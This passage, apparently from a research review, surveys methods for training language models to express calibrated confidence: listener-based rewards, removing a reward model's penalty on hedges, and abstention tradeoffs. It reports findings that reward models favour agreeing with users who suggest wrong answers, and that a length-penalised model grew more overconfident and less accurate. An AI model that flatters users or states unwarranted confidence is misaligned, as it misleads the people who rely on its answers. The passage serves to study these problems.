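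Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) based their listener-aware fine-tuning method, LACIE, on this principle. Damani and colleagues describe it as a setup with a speaker and a listener, in which the speaker's reward depends on how confident the listener judges it to be. The aim is similar to that of the Brier formula, though the reward is calculated differently. The speaker should score well when the listener accepts a right answer or doubts a wrong one, and badly when a firm tone persuades the listener of something false.

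Band and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to long answers in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a long answer calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions. They first fine-tuned a model to include statements of confidence in its answers, then rewarded it for answers that helped a simulated reader make good predictions.

Suppose a model writes a biography and the reader has to predict the subject's year of birth. If the model wrongly states "1974" without hedging, the reader makes a confident mistake. If it leaves the date out, the reader has to guess. If it writes "She was probably born in 1974", the reader can put some probability on 1974 and spread the rest over other years. A reward based on the reader's predictions can therefore discourage both overconfidence and omission. Omission was a weakness of the training in *LoGU*.

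Listener-based training works well only if the simulated listener interprets hedges as people do. If the listener is a language model that takes "likely" to mean 90%, the speaker will learn to use the word for answers that are 90% likely to be right, and people who take it to mean 70% will underestimate how reliable those answers are. People also interpret hedges differently from one another, and interpretations vary between languages. The speaker might also learn phrases that influence the simulated listener but mean little to a person, so the method needs testing on people.

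### Removing a penalty on hedges from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' bias against hedges without retraining them. A reward model turns a question and an answer into a long list of activations, h, and then computes the score from that list. The researchers took hedged and plain versions of the same answers, as in their test of the bias, averaged the activations for each version, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, u, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations for every new answer:

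$$h'=h-\alpha\,(u\cdot h)\,u$$

Here u · h measures how strongly an answer shows the direction, and α is the strength of the correction. When α is 1, the correction removes the entire component along u.

When reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the final activations, as they usually do, complete removal makes the hedged and plain examples score the same on average. Any remaining preference must then favour the hedge on some answers and the plain version on others. If the reward model carries information about which answers are right, that information can now determine which version scores higher.

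The results fit this account. The correction reduced the bias in all five reward models. A model still scored answers higher without the hedge when it ranked the right answer first, but it now scored them higher with the hedge when it ranked a wrong answer first.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the correction, which also worked on the more varied answers in that test. Where the original and corrected reward models disagreed, GPT-5.1 judged that the corrected models' choices expressed more uncertainty.

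The right strength is hard to predict. The researchers also used the method in their test with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high". The table gives the correlation between the preferred label and correctness for three of the models.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
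| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Fully removing the direction doubled the correlation for one model but cut it by more than half for the other two, presumably because the direction also carried useful information. Removing it at 1.5 times full strength left the correlation close to zero for all three.

The correction changes which existing answers the reward model prefers. Fein and colleagues did not train a chat model on the corrected scores, so they did not test whether the correction would make a chatbot hedge in the right places. Later work by some of the same researchers gives reason for caution.

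### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias in a reward model can push training towards another. The features that a reward model wrongly rewards, such as length and a confident tone, tend to be correlated. If a developer stops rewarding one of them, the language model can still increase its score through the others.

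Their main experiment corrected for length rather than hedging. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with Skywork's Llama reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the penalty at its highest setting, each averaged over four runs.

| | No length penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
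| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as the researchers intended. But the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia, and its confidence became less informative. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the correction had worked.

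Part of the reason may be that a hedge takes up tokens. At the highest setting, the penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, so a ten-token phrase added 0.8 points to the penalty. But the researchers measured confidence as a number, and a high number is no shorter than a low one, so the shift may reflect a more general change towards assertive answers.

Without the length penalty, training left stated confidence unchanged, even though this reward model strongly prefers plain answers to hedged ones. So a biased reward model doesn't always make a language model state higher confidence. However, the language model had been through preference training before the experiment, which may have left little for the reward to change. The researchers also did not count hedges.

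Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction succeeds, moves the bias elsewhere or makes the language model worse. The result of preference training depends on the starting model, π₀, as well as the reward, so the same corrected reward can improve one model and harm another while its score on the fixed set stays the same. This is true even if the fixed set includes a perfect measure of each answer's quality.

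The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 was unchanged after Fein and colleagues' correction, so they could still identify good answers in that set. But this accuracy doesn't measure what a language model would learn from them. Training might push the language model towards vague answers, which reward models seem to favour more than people do, or towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing a single direction did not fix that bias without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

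This is a reason for caution about the hedging correction, but it doesn't show that the correction fails. To test it, researchers could train one copy of a language model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare their accuracy, answer length, agreement with users, and how often and where they hedge. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with at least two starting models. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to rule out a shift to another bias.

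### The cost of too much hedging

A reward that discourages overconfidence can also overcorrect. Developers of newer reward models tried to remove the preference for long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised long correct answers instead. A similar overcorrection for overconfidence would teach a model to hedge even on settled facts, such as the capital of France.

The Brier reward has some protection against this, because stating too little confidence costs as much as stating too much. Hedging everything equally also earns less than hedging selectively, but the difference can be small. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest:

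| What the model states | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.20 |
| 60% every time | 0.36 |
| 90% or 30%, as appropriate | 0.45 |

The gain from the last step, 0.09, is the variance of the model's chances of being right. If most questions are about equally hard for the model, the variance is low and a useful hedge gets barely more reward than a routine one. Training questions that range from very easy to very hard would make the difference larger.

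Withholding answers has a more obvious drawback. In their 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers were consistent, and decline if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers in the table are the accuracy minus the score with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
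|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini's right answers fell by 10 points and its wrong answers by 19. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter. Most users would probably accept either tradeoff for medical advice, but perhaps not when looking for ideas they can check themselves.

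About a third of the answers that Gemini withheld were right, so hedging them would have been more useful than refusing to answer. The Brier reward also favours hedging, because an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right earns about 0.11 on average if the model states that chance, while declining to answer earns nothing.
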